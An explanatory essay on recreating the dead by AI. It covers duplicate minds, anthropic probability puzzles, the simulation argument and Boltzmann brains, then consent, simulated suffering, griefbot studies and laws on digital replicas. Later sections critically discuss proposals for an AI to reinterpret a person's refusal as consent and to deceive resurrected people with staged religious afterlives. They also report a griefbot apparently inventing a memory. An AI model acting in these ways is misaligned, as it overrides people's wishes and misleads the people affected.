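Bostrom considers a computer whose components each give the right output 99% of the time. It will nearly always go wrong, but on very rare runs every component will happen to be right. He then considers only these lucky runs while gradually lowering the 99% until the outputs are pure noise. The computer runs a mind at the start of this process, but by the end chance is merely imitating one. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience would vanish at a precise level of reliability. It can't vanish piece by piece either, because every piece depends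 on equally unreliable parts. He suggests that the *quantity* of experience falls, so a computer might have 0.85 of a toothache that feels exactly as bad as a whole one. The alternative, he says, is that there is no fact about whether the program is running, and he thinks fractions would be a useful way to make our vague idea of a mind more precise.

The views have very different consequences for the thousand copies of Clara:

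| View | Toothaches the AI adds |
|---|---|
| Duplication | 1,000 |
| Duplication, if each computer supports 0.85 of an experience | 850 |
| Unification, if no matching brain exists elsewhere | 1 |
| Unification, if a matching brain already exists elsewhere | 0 |

Under Unification, small differences between the copies could also greatly change the number of experiences. If each Clara saw a different number on the wall, their experiences would no longer match exactly, and there might be a thousand painful experiences instead of one. It is hard to believe that painting different numbers on the walls could cause so much more suffering.

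The same issue arises when someone switches copies off. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks us to imagine learning that all humans live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running. Duplication implies that an enormous amount of experience would be lost if the operators closed 99 of them, while Unification implies that nobody would lose anything. Duplication seems the better view, mainly because Unification makes the harm of hurting someone depend on whether an exact copy of that person exists in another galaxy.

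### What to expect before being copied

Suppose a scanner leaves Clara alive on Earth and builds a copy of her on Mars. She might think she has a 50% chance of waking up on Mars. Aaronson asks whether she could raise that chance by ordering a thousand copies there. It is unclear what she would be assigning a probability to, since she already knows that one woman will wake on Earth and the others on Mars. If identity can branch, she should perhaps expect to wake up as every one of them. Once awake, though, each woman can reasonably wonder where she is until she looks out of the window.

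Aaronson adapts a purer version of the puzzle from Bostrom. Clara falls asleep in a white, windowless room, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a thousand copies of Clara wake in a thousand identical rooms. If it lands tails, only Clara wakes. If a woman wakes in a white room knowing all this, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

One rule, which philosophers call the *self-sampling assumption*, tells her to treat herself as a random member of whichever group exists. Someone was certain to wake in a white room either way, so she has learned nothing about the coin, and the probability of heads is still 1/2. The *self-indication assumption* gives extra weight to possibilities that contain more people in her situation:

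P(heads) = (½ × 1,000) / (½ × 1,000 + ½ × 1) = 1,000/1,001

Many people prefer 1/2, because the other answer makes it sound as if a warehouse of souls were waiting for bodies. Aaronson shows what this costs by painting 999 of the thousand rooms blue. A woman who wakes in a white room then has strong evidence for tails under the self-sampling assumption, because if the coin had landed heads, she would probably have woken in a blue one:

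P(heads) = (½ × 1/1,000) / (½ × 1/1,000 + ½ × 1) = 1/1,001

The self-indication assumption now gives 1/2, because there is one woman in a white room either way. So each rule gives an intuitive answer in one version and an extreme answer in the other.

A third rule, the *Halfer Rule*, gives 1/2 in both. Under this rule, people revise their beliefs about the world using only the impersonal part of what they learn. Here that part is "someone woke in a white room", which was certain from the start. Conitzer (2016), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues that the rule leads to beliefs that nobody could reasonably hold. For example, suppose there are exactly two copies of Clara, each sees a separate coin toss, and one of them sees heads. The chance that both coins landed the same way is still 1/2. But the impersonal fact is only that at least one coin landed heads, which leaves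 three equally likely cases: both heads, or heads on either one alone. The rule therefore gives 1/3. It would also give 1/3 if she had seen tails, so she should have known before looking that she would change her mind whatever she saw.

### Why the dispute persists

Most of the argument concerns a smaller puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. If a coin lands heads, experimenters wake Beauty on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it and wake her again on Tuesday. "Halfers" think that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/2, while "thirders" say 1/3. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* describes a problem for halfers. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, ordinary updating raises her probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, even though she knows nothing more of relevance than anyone else predicting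 a fair coin toss after a good night's sleep.

*Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) defends 1/3 by introducing a visitor, Prince Probability, who opens a laboratory door without knowing how the coin landed. In Clara's case, he would choose one of the thousand rooms at random. Every room has a woman in it after heads, but only one does after tails. If he finds a woman, he should be 1,000/1,001 confident of heads, and it seems odd for her to disagree when they have the same information. A halfer can reply that their information differs, because the prince could have found the room empty, while the woman could not have observed her own absence.

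Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter either. In 2,000 runs, about a million wakings would follow heads and about a thousand would follow tails, yet only half the tosses would land heads. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about whether to count wakings or tosses.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the answer depends on whether there are rules about how beliefs should change over time. If there are, Beauty should plausibly keep her earlier belief of 1/2, because she always expected to wake. If her belief only has to fit her current evidence, it should be 1/3. This makes the case of copies harder than Beauty's, because a copy may be a new person with no earlier belief of her own to keep.

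Both main rules also have strange consequences for astronomy. If the universe could be infinite, the self-indication assumption implies that we should be certain it is, without making any observations. Aaronson illustrates the problem with the self-sampling assumption using two theories. Both predict one civilisation of two-legged creatures, and the second also predicts a trillion civilisations of nine-legged creatures. Under the assumption, we could apparently reject the second theory just because we have two legs.

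### The simulation argument

These rules matter to everyone if future intelligences will make many copies of past people, because we may be among the copies. The plan to recover the dead by simulating history would create such copies, and they would not know they were being simulated.

In 2003 Bostrom gave a formula for the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in *ancestor simulations*, which are simulations that a civilisation runs of its own past:

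f_sim = (f_p × f_i × N) / (f_p × f_i × N + 1)

f_p is the fraction of human-level civilisations that become advanced enough to run such simulations, f_i is the fraction of those that want to, and N is the average number each of those runs. The 1 stands for a civilisation's real history. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes advanced enough, one in ten of those wants to run simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then f_p × f_i × N is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and the fraction is 1,000/1,001. By this reckoning, you would be about as likely to be living in a simulation as the woman in the white room is to be a heads copy under the self-indication assumption.

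The argument has four premises:

1. A simulation of a brain in enough detail would be conscious.
2. An advanced civilisation could run an enormous number of ancestor simulations.
3. Simulated and real histories contain roughly similar numbers of people like us.
4. If you know that a fraction *x* of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no other relevant information, you should believe to degree *x* that you do too.

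Bostrom supports the second premise with estimates of the limits of computing, which suggest that a mature civilisation using one planet's resources could simulate all of humanity's mental history in a second with less than a millionth of its computing power. The first three premises imply only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations get that far, almost none that do are interested in running such simulations, or almost everyone like us lives in a simulation. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, argues for lack of interest. Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, stresses that the fourth premise is a separate step, and many of the objections concern it.

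Bostrom himself helped to find a mistake involving the third premise. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) point out that civilisations that never run simulations might have much longer histories than those that do. Suppose, for example, that one civilisation has a trillion people and dies out, while another has 100 billion and then simulates its past nine times. The formula gives the proportion of people who are simulated as 4.5/5.5, or 82%. But 900 billion people live in simulations and 1.1 trillion don't, so the correct proportion is 45%.

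Bostrom and Kulczycki suggest two repairs, and either seems good enough. One is to assume that the average populations don't differ by an astronomical factor, say more than a million. The other is to rank people by how close their births were to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. However long a history lasts, at most one person in it has a rank of exactly one billion, so someone with that rank can compare numbers of histories instead of total populations.

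### Doubts about consciousness and counting

In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) challenge the first premise. They think brains may be analogue devices, which depend on continuously varying quantities such as the size of a neuron's spike or the electric field around it. If *panpsychism* is true, so that experience or something like it is a basic property of matter, a digital brain might only represent experience, as a simulated storm only represents rain. We could then be living in a simulation only if we were real brains connected to a computer. Summers and Arvan doubt that an advanced civilisation would give many brains lives as dull or painful as ours.

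The fact that brains are analogue is not much of a problem, since a digital model can be accurate to within a brain's own noise. The argument relies mostly on panpsychism, which is presented only as a serious possibility. How much this possibility should reassure us depends on how we answer the coin puzzle. Suppose there is a 50% chance that simulated people are conscious, and that there would be a thousand of them for every real person. Under the self-sampling assumption, your chance of living in a simulation is about 50%. Under the self-indication assumption it is 99.8%, because that rule gives more weight to possibilities with more conscious people.

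The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, attacks the fourth premise. He imagines a rational woman called Rat, who knows that over 90% of people like her are "Sims", or conscious simulated people. Last night she stubbed her toe while watching baseball, drinking beer and thinking about Bostrom's argument, in a way that probably no other human ever has. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had that experience or a Sim who hasn't. Almost nobody has had it, so nearly all Sims are sumans, as are at least 85% of people overall. By the fourth premise, Rat should be over 90% confident that she is a Sim and at least 85% confident that she is a suman. But she knows that she had the experience, so she is a suman only if she is human, and her confidence in the two claims can't add up to more than 100%.

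The obvious reply is that "suman" is an artificial category. Bostrom (2005) addresses this kind of challenge in *The simulation argument*. Weatherson answers that evidence should bear on natural categories, such as "human", even more than on artificial ones. He also suggests that Rat may have evidence that no Sim has. If seeing a dagger involves a real dagger and real eyes, a Sim who seems to see one has different evidence, even if the experience feels the same. He concludes that Rat may reasonably be confident that she is human, but not that she must be.

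A better fix is to count only people who share all of Rat's experiences. Among them, "suman" and "human" refer to the same people, so the contradiction disappears. But the simulation argument then needs Sims whose experiences match ours exactly, so a million simulated Victorians would be irrelevant. The most relevant Sims would be accurate copies of particular people.

The numbers of simulated and real people are also hard to know. Thomas points out in *Simulation expectation* that if we live in a simulation, what we know about computers and history comes from inside it, so we have little evidence about how many people live outside. He therefore argues from the expected ratio of simulated to real people. Even a 1% chance of a million simulated people for every real one gives an expected ratio of at least 10,000 to 1. But under the self-sampling assumption, that 1% chance gives you only about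 a 1% chance of living in a simulation, so the argument needs something closer to the self-indication assumption.

### Duplicates that arise by chance

*Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) objects that similar reasoning leads to a conflicting conclusion, that you formed in a random fluctuation. Cosmologists call the isolated brains that would form this way in an endless universe *Boltzmann brains*, and some of their leading models predict that these will far outnumber ordinary brains in your exact state. Pittard examines the possibility that you are a Boltzmann brain in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*.

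Pittard relies on a principle called *Center Indifference*. If two observers in the same world both fit your evidence, you should be equally confident of being either. So if 1,000 brains share your exact experience and 999 of them formed by chance, you should be 99.9% confident that yours did. He argues that both possibilities involve exactly the same world, so neither can be a simpler or better theory of it. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects even this sort of principle because it treats uncertainty as if it were risk. Someone who has no idea which duplicate they are doesn't know the odds the way a gambler rolling a fair die does.

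Even with the principle, you can't sensibly conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain, since you would then have no real evidence for the cosmology that led you there. Many philosophers think this ends the matter. Pittard thinks it doesn't, because if the evidence for such brains ever seemed overwhelming, you would have to choose between three explanations:

- The brains really are that common, in which case you probably are one and can't trust the evidence.
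- Cosmologists have the evidence you think they have, but it is misleading, or the brains don't share your experiences.
- Cosmologists never found such evidence, and you are dreaming or the victim of some deception.

Only the second lets you keep trusting your general picture of the world. To show that it might not be the most reasonable, Pittard imagines collecting 100 coins from fountains, sofas and shops, tossing them and seeing every one land tails. The chance of 100 fair coins all landing the same way is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so you might reasonably suspect that you were dreaming. Extremely strong evidence for Boltzmann brains could similarly give you reason to distrust your memory of that evidence. Pittard accepts that today's cosmology is far too unsettled to provide evidence that strong.

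Dogramaci and Schoenfield argued in 2025 that Center Indifference must be wrong because, under it, even someone who knew they were an ordinary, reliable observer could not become confident that most brains with their evidence were Boltzmann brains. Pittard replies that they underestimate how common Boltzmann brains can be among brains with one particular set of evidence. Suppose that only 10% of brains with orderly experiences are Boltzmann brains, formed by chance. An ordinary person who tosses 100 coins has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of seeing 100 tails, but a Boltzmann brain is as likely to "remember" 100 tails as any other number. Nearly all brains with that memory would therefore be Boltzmann brains, even though Boltzmann brains are a small minority overall.

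Living in a simulation would damage our knowledge much less. Chalmers has argued that most of our ordinary beliefs would still be true, because tables and trees would exist but be made of something unexpected. If the builders modelled the simulation on their own past, people inside it would also have some reason to trust what they had learned about computers.

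## Reasons for and against bringing people back

An AI that could rebuild Einstein would still need a reason to do it. Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to recreate everyone, so he considers leaving money in a bank account, where it would earn compound interest, to pay for his own reconstruction. But he doubts that anyone can know whether today's financial system would still matter after an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines rapidly design better and better machines.

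Some people think the living have a duty to the dead. Turchin takes this idea from Fedorov and argues that we couldn't stop at bringing back one person. If an AI brought back only Clara, she would be lonely, and she would have the same duty to her parents that her children had to her. Her parents would have the same duty to theirs, and so on, until everyone who had ever lived was back, perhaps including animals. Each person brought back would have someone else to ask for, but it doesn't follow that the AI would have to agree every time. The duty to Clara's mother is Clara's, and the AI wouldn't take it on by helping Clara, just as someone who pays for a friend's operation doesn't take on all the friend's debts.

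Affection is a more ordinary motive. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish relatives who want what is good for the person they lost from those who mainly want to end their own grief, and expect the second group to accept a quicker, less complete copy. Affection gives little reason to recreate a farm worker who died in 1400, since nobody alive misses him. An AI might recreate people from that long ago to study its own history, but a researcher has no obvious reason to look after them once the study is over.

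Supporters also compare reconstruction to emergency medicine. They argue that if doctors should restart a girl's heart a minute after it stops, an AI should bring back a girl who died in 1930, because a life doesn't lose its value over time. The comparison assumes that the copy would be the girl. A doctor who let a patient die and then produced a healthy replica would still have to explain why they let the patient die.

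### Who benefits

Satisfying a dead woman's relatives and continuing her life are separate goals, and a copy could achieve either without the other. Immortality-for-others requires only that the copy satisfy the relatives. Turchin and Chernyakov point out that lost information is not a problem for this goal, because the copy has fewer expectations to meet when the relatives have forgotten details. If Clara's sister no longer remembers how Clara laughed, the copy's laugh doesn't have to match Clara's.

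An accurate copy of Clara might please her family much less. She might be angry about how they divided her jewellery, or admit that she never liked those summers by the sea. If the goal is immortality-for-self, this isn't a defect, since Clara would have wanted to keep her opinions.

Relatives want more than a copy that meets their expectations. Turchin and Chernyakov note that a parent wants her own child and would not accept one who only looks identical. A copy that passes the relatives' test may therefore comfort them only as long as they believe it is the person they lost, or avoid asking whether it is.

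Even an accurate copy might not stay accurate for long. In what Turchin and Chernyakov call "the main paradox of resurrection", the AI would gather countless small details to recreate a person, then immediately start changing her so that she could cope with a new world. They suggest saving effort by building the improved version directly. The difference matters for Clara, because if she wakes up and decides to change, she is doing what living people do, whereas an AI that changes her before she wakes has made a less accurate copy.

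### Consent and refusal

Most people who have died left no instructions about reconstruction, because they had never heard of it. Doctors face a similar problem when a stranger arrives at a hospital unconscious. They assume that most people want to live and treat the stranger, but they generally respect a refusal if they know of one. Under the same rule, an AI could bring back people who had left no instructions but not people who had refused. The AI would also have less reason to hurry than a doctor whose patient may die that night. If Clara's records are safe, it can spend another century looking for evidence of what she wanted.

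The AI could instead wake Clara, ask whether she wants to be alive, and let her die if she doesn't. But if she had refused in advance, waking her would already override her refusal, and she would have to face death a second time.

Turchin thinks a future society could solve most of the problems that make people want to die, such as intense pain, humiliation or unrequited love. In extreme cases, he suggests splitting someone into two personalities, one made of the parts that want to live and one of the parts that want to disappear, and switching off the second. But the survivor would be glad to be alive only because the AI had removed the parts that objected, and an AI could use the same method to get anyone's consent to anything.

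For people who refused in advance to be recreated, Turchin suggests leaving them out of a simulated history and using background characters to play their parts in other people's lives. But he argues that refusing may backfire. Suppose nine friendly AIs and one hostile AI would each make a copy of Clara. If she refuses, the friendly ones may respect her wishes while the hostile one ignores them, so the only copy would be the one it tortures. Turchin concludes that an AI probably shouldn't take such a refusal literally, and should work out what she would have wanted if she had known the odds.

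In this example, one copy of Clara is tortured whether or not she refuses, but refusing raises the share of her copies in hostile hands from 10% to 100%. This matters if she should expect to wake up as a random one of her copies, which is very uncertain. Turchin's argument would also make refusing almost impossible, because an AI could reinterpret any no as a yes.

### Repeating the suffering of history

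Simulating history to recover the dead would mean simulating plagues, famines and wars. If the simulated people were conscious, they would suffer through them. Some writers call this *mindcrime*, meaning serious harm to minds inside a computer.

Turchin proposes that the AI skip the worst moments by switching off a person's experience when their pain passes a certain threshold and calculating only the after-effects. He suggests the threshold could be a level of pain most people never reach, such as that of burning to death, so that the gaps would not affect most people's identity. But this would leave most of history's suffering in place, including ordinary hunger, grief and toothache.

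A lower threshold creates a problem that Turchin acknowledges. If the AI can work out how a night of agony changed someone without simulating it, it can presumably do the same for other nights, and then it doesn't need to simulate history at all. If it can't, each night it skips makes the copy less accurate. In his example, someone has a toothache all night, then has to decide whether to pay for an implant. The AI could simulate the night to learn what the person decides, or spare them the pain and choose the decision at random.

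The AI might also have to simulate history many times, probably discarding a great many attempts that didn't match the surviving records. The people in those attempts would have suffered too. Because their lives would differ, most of this suffering would count even if identical experiences count only once.

### Damaged and deceived minds

Errors could also hurt the copy. The first human emulation might be confused, in pain or, like today's fly models, unable to form a lasting memory. Its builders could test the method on animals first, but they would have to try it on a person to learn whether childhood memories survive. They could pause and repair a faulty copy if they noticed the fault, but they might miss it if they had adjusted the copy until it talked like a contented person.

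Turchin's plan for simulated history includes deception. Few people expect to wake up in a computer, so the AI would first place each person in an afterlife like the one their religion described, then gradually teach them the truth. This might be kinder than a sudden shock. But the AI would mislead a medieval nun, for example, about what she cared about most, since she would believe she had reached heaven and only later learn that a machine had staged it.

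Turchin and Chernyakov reject the similar but smaller-scale idea of raising a clone of a dead person in an artificial version of the past, as in *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his town is a television set. They think imprisoning a clone in this way seems ethically questionable. If it is, it is hard to see why doing the same to billions of simulated people would be acceptable.

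### Why not create new people instead?

Another objection is that an AI could do more good by creating new people. As Turchin presents it, recreating the dead would add to the world's suffering, use a lot of resources, and produce people who needed expensive rehabilitation to live in the future. New people could be healthy and well adapted from the start. Turchin replies that society doesn't reason this way now. It cares for terminally ill patients even though paying surrogate mothers to have healthy babies would be much cheaper.

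His comparison works only if the copy continues the dead person's life. A patient already exists and will lose something if the hospital spends its money on babies instead. If the copy of Clara is a new woman with Clara's memories, she is only one of the new people an AI could create, and it might prefer someone who wouldn't wake up grieving for a family that died a century ago. If the copy really is Clara, she has a much stronger claim, because bringing her back gives her more of the life she lost when she died. An AI with enough resources could both bring back the dead and create new people, but it would still have to decide which to do first.

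### Who gets the house?

Suppose Clara dies, her husband remarries, and her daughter inherits the house. Thirty years later, a copy of Clara wakes up and asks to move back in.

Chalmers thinks that DigiDave would presumably have some rights, even if BioDave kept Dave's house and friends. In Clara's case the original has not survived, so the copy's claims would compete with those of her heirs.

Some rights depend only on what someone is like now. Anyone who can suffer has a claim not to be tortured, so a thousand conscious copies of Clara would have a thousand such claims. Other rights, such as those of ownership and marriage, depend on history. Clara owned the house because she bought it, and a thousand copies can't each own all of it. Voting is harder to classify, because if every conscious adult should have a vote, anyone with enough computers could win an election by creating people who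 would vote for them.

Even if everyone agreed that the copy was Clara, she might not get her house back. Courts already face a similar problem when a missing person comes home after being declared dead, since the heirs may have sold the property and the spouse may have remarried. People who planned to be copied could avoid some disputes by signing an agreement first, although friends would be harder to divide than property. For example, BioDave might keep the house and DigiDave the savings, and both would remember agreeing to it.

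### Which concerns depend on consciousness

Some of these concerns disappear if the copy feels nothing, and others don't:

| Concern | If the copy feels nothing | If the copy is conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The dead person's wishes and privacy may still matter | Someone may also wake up to a life she refused |
| Suffering in simulated history | Nobody suffers | People suffer as they did in the past |
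| Damage and deception | The copy may mislead living people | The copy itself may suffer or live under an illusion |
| Use of resources | Only living people can benefit | The copy can benefit too |
| Property and status | The copy's owner may use it to make claims | The copy may have claims of its own |
| Effects on grieving people | They may find comfort or come to harm | They may find comfort or come to harm |

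There is very little evidence that today's imitations feel anything, so the middle column is the better guide to how people use them now.

### Chatbots of the dead

A *griefbot*, or *deadbot*, is a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. Startups make them from emails, photographs and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. People can also make their own by describing a dead relative to an ordinary chatbot.

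In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 bereaved people talk to two imitations of someone they had lost, for about 20 minutes each. One imitation spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them in the third person. GPT-4 wrote the replies, working only from the participant's description, and a researcher checked and lightly edited them. Most participants liked the experience. One said the first-person version gave her "the closure I needed so bad".

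Participants cared more about whether a reply sounded right than about whether it was accurate. A chatbot imitating one man's stepfather got the facts right but used a greeting the stepfather would never have used, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. But sounding right is a weak test of likeness. Another participant was struck when her chatbot asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where the question had come from, but a chatbot could ask almost any grieving person the same thing.

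For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used deadbots for one month to two years. Most reported emotional relief. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the imitation, she felt that her grandmother was forgiving her, although she knew it wasn't real.

These users also shaped the imitations to suit themselves. They left out family secrets and corrected replies that sounded wrong. When the imitation of one man's uncle forgot things, the man attributed it to his uncle's age. A woman said she was gradually forgetting how stern her father had been, because she didn't want him to be like that. The imitation may have comforted her partly because it was unlike him. In this way, an imitation can provide immortality-for-others without providing immortality-for-self.

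Another woman showed her imitation grandmother an old photograph. The chatbot replied that it had been windy that day, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. She had no memory of this and couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had invented it. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) reports that the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward has since named this kind of problem "mnemonic distortion". In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), one user of companion chatbots compares talking to an imitation of the dead with talking at a grave. Unlike a grave, though, a chatbot can add new stories about the person who died.

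### Do griefbots help people grieve?

In Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. Ghost of a Deceased Loved One*, the technology ethicist Nora Lindemann worries that with a griefbot, "people don't need to adjust to a world without this person". Several of Manning and colleagues' participants feared that they or their relatives would come to rely on the chatbot, and Li and Lan found that many users were wary of becoming too dependent on one.

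Some evidence suggests that people stop using griefbots on their own. In a small study by Anna Xygkou and colleagues, described in Undark (2024), most users talked to their griefbots for less than a year, mainly to get through the first and most intense stage of grief. But nine of Li and Lan's 26 users had already been using theirs for a year or more.

Neither Manning and colleagues nor Li and Lan compared their participants with similar mourners who had no chatbot, so their studies can't show whether griefbots speed up recovery or delay it. Their participants were also unusually willing to try one. *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not turn to such chatbots after losing a partner.

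Users may also lose the griefbot. The law researcher Edina Harbinja told Communications of the ACM that these services need money and maintenance to keep running. If a popular one failed, its users could feel that they had lost the same person twice.

### Speaking for the dead in public

In May 2025, an Arizona judge watched a video of an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage shooting in 2021. The likeness addressed the man who had shot him and spoke of forgiveness. Pelkey's sister wrote the script, based on what she thought he would have said. She had not forgiven the man herself and wanted him to get the maximum sentence. The judge praised the video and imposed ten and a half years, one year more than the prosecutors had requested. Everyone in court knew that the video was artificial, but Pelkey's face and voice may still have made his sister's opinion of his views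 more persuasive than if she had read it aloud.

In August 2025, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, who was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents had created it to campaign for gun control. Oliver would have been 25 by then, and nobody can know exactly what he would have said. Concerns about attributing new words to a dead person apply whether or not the likeness is conscious.

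### Rules on imitating the dead

Chinese rules that came into force on 15 July 2026 cover AI services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Providers must not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent, and they must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI. The rules also ban virtual relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). This ban would presumably prevent a company from offering a child an imitation of a dead parent.

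The rules exclude services such as work assistants and question-answering tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. It isn't obvious how this exclusion applies to Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot that 17 of Li and Lan's 26 users had used to simulate a dead friend or relative. Reminding users that they are talking to an AI may also not achieve much. In Manning and colleagues' experiment, some participants started calling the chatbot "grandma" or "grandpa" even when it spoke about the dead person in the third person. The woman with the scarf already knew she was talking to an AI, and a reminder wouldn't have told her whether the story was true. It would have helped more if the chatbot had shown which of its memories came from her and which it had made up.

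Other rules concern consent. In September 2026, China's top court issued guidelines under which making or sharing a recognisable digital replica of someone without their consent infringes their rights, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). Roya News' *China moves to tighten controls as “digital deceased avatars” industry surges* describes draft rules on "digital humans" that would also ban replicas without consent. Public consultation on the draft closed on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services*. The dead can't give consent, so someone else has to act for them, and China's Civil Code lets close relatives sue over misuse of a dead person's name, likeness or reputation.

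In the United States, a California law that took effect in 2025 lets heirs sue over unauthorised digital replicas of dead people in films and recordings, but only if the dead person's name, voice or likeness has commercial value. This excludes most people. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, proposed a federal right, lasting up to 70 years after death, to control digital replicas.

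The European Union's data protection law covers only the living. Member states can add protections for the dead, and Harbinja told Communications of the ACM that some do to a limited extent. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Denmark's government went further in 2025, proposing to protect people from realistic imitations of themselves until 50 years after their death.

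These measures protect the dead more from strangers than from their own families. Relatives are the most likely to want a griefbot, and they can often give permission for one, as Igor Kiriluk's mother did. According to Communications of the ACM, people who object to being recreated can do no more than tell their family and friends clearly and hope they listen.
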